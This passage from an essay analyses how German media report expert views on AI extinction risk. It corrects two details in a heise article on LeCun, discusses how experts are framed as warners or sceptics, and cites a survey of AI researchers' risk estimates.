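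These asides and the phrase "bold statements" under the headline are the author's own. They show some distance from LeCun, but they don't show whether the author thinks AI could destroy humanity. The verbs are mostly neutral, such as "says" and "believes", but heise produced the English version with technical assistance, and the original verbs may be stronger or weaker. Translation can also blur who is speaking. "People learn visually, not through language" appears in the English text as fact, although it is clearly LeCun's opinion. German journalists can mark such a sentence as reported speech by using a subjunctive form that English lacks.

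Two details in the article are inaccurate. According to the article, OpenAI had defined AGI by profit, but that definition came from its agreement with Microsoft. The company's public charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The article also lists the weights of Meta's Llama models as an exception to the company's openness, but the weights are what Meta let people download. Critics who denied that Llama was open source pointed to its licence and its undisclosed training data.

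### One voice at a time

Much coverage divides the experts into warners and sceptics, as Deutschlandfunk did in September 2026. This division is easy to follow and partly true, but it groups LeCun, who thinks the technology takes the wrong approach, with someone who finds it powerful enough to worry about biased decisions now. When coverage quotes one expert on each side, readers may assume that the profession is evenly divided.

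In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The survey predates the results of 2026, but even then a typical respondent would have been hard to place among the warners or the sceptics.

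The "emw" article quotes only one expert, which avoids suggesting an even split but doesn't tell readers how many of his colleagues disagree. Heise has done the same with the warners. *Reckless*, a 2024 article whose author is unknown, covered the open letter in which AI company employees complained about safety, and commented that the letter reinforced the image of an industry that ignores risks far too much.

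Two German reports from the autumn of 2026 lead with the warners more dramatically. The headline of *KI außer Kontrolle?* has a scientist warning of the "Auslöschung der Menschheit" (extinction of humanity), while Hinton's 10 per cent appears only in the summary. The summary adds that "ausgerechnet" (of all people) Altman is calling for stricter safety rules, which hints at the suspicion about motives without explaining it. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nobelpreisträger über KI* recommends a documentary in which leading computer scientists follow the idea through to the possible extinction of civilisation. It calls this perhaps the most important TV documentary of the year, and its headline quotes a Nobel laureate who thinks we are probably in the last second of humanity's day. The "emw" article is calmer and much more technical than either report. It also addresses a different question and appeared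 more than a year and a half earlier, before most of the events that alarmed people in 2026.
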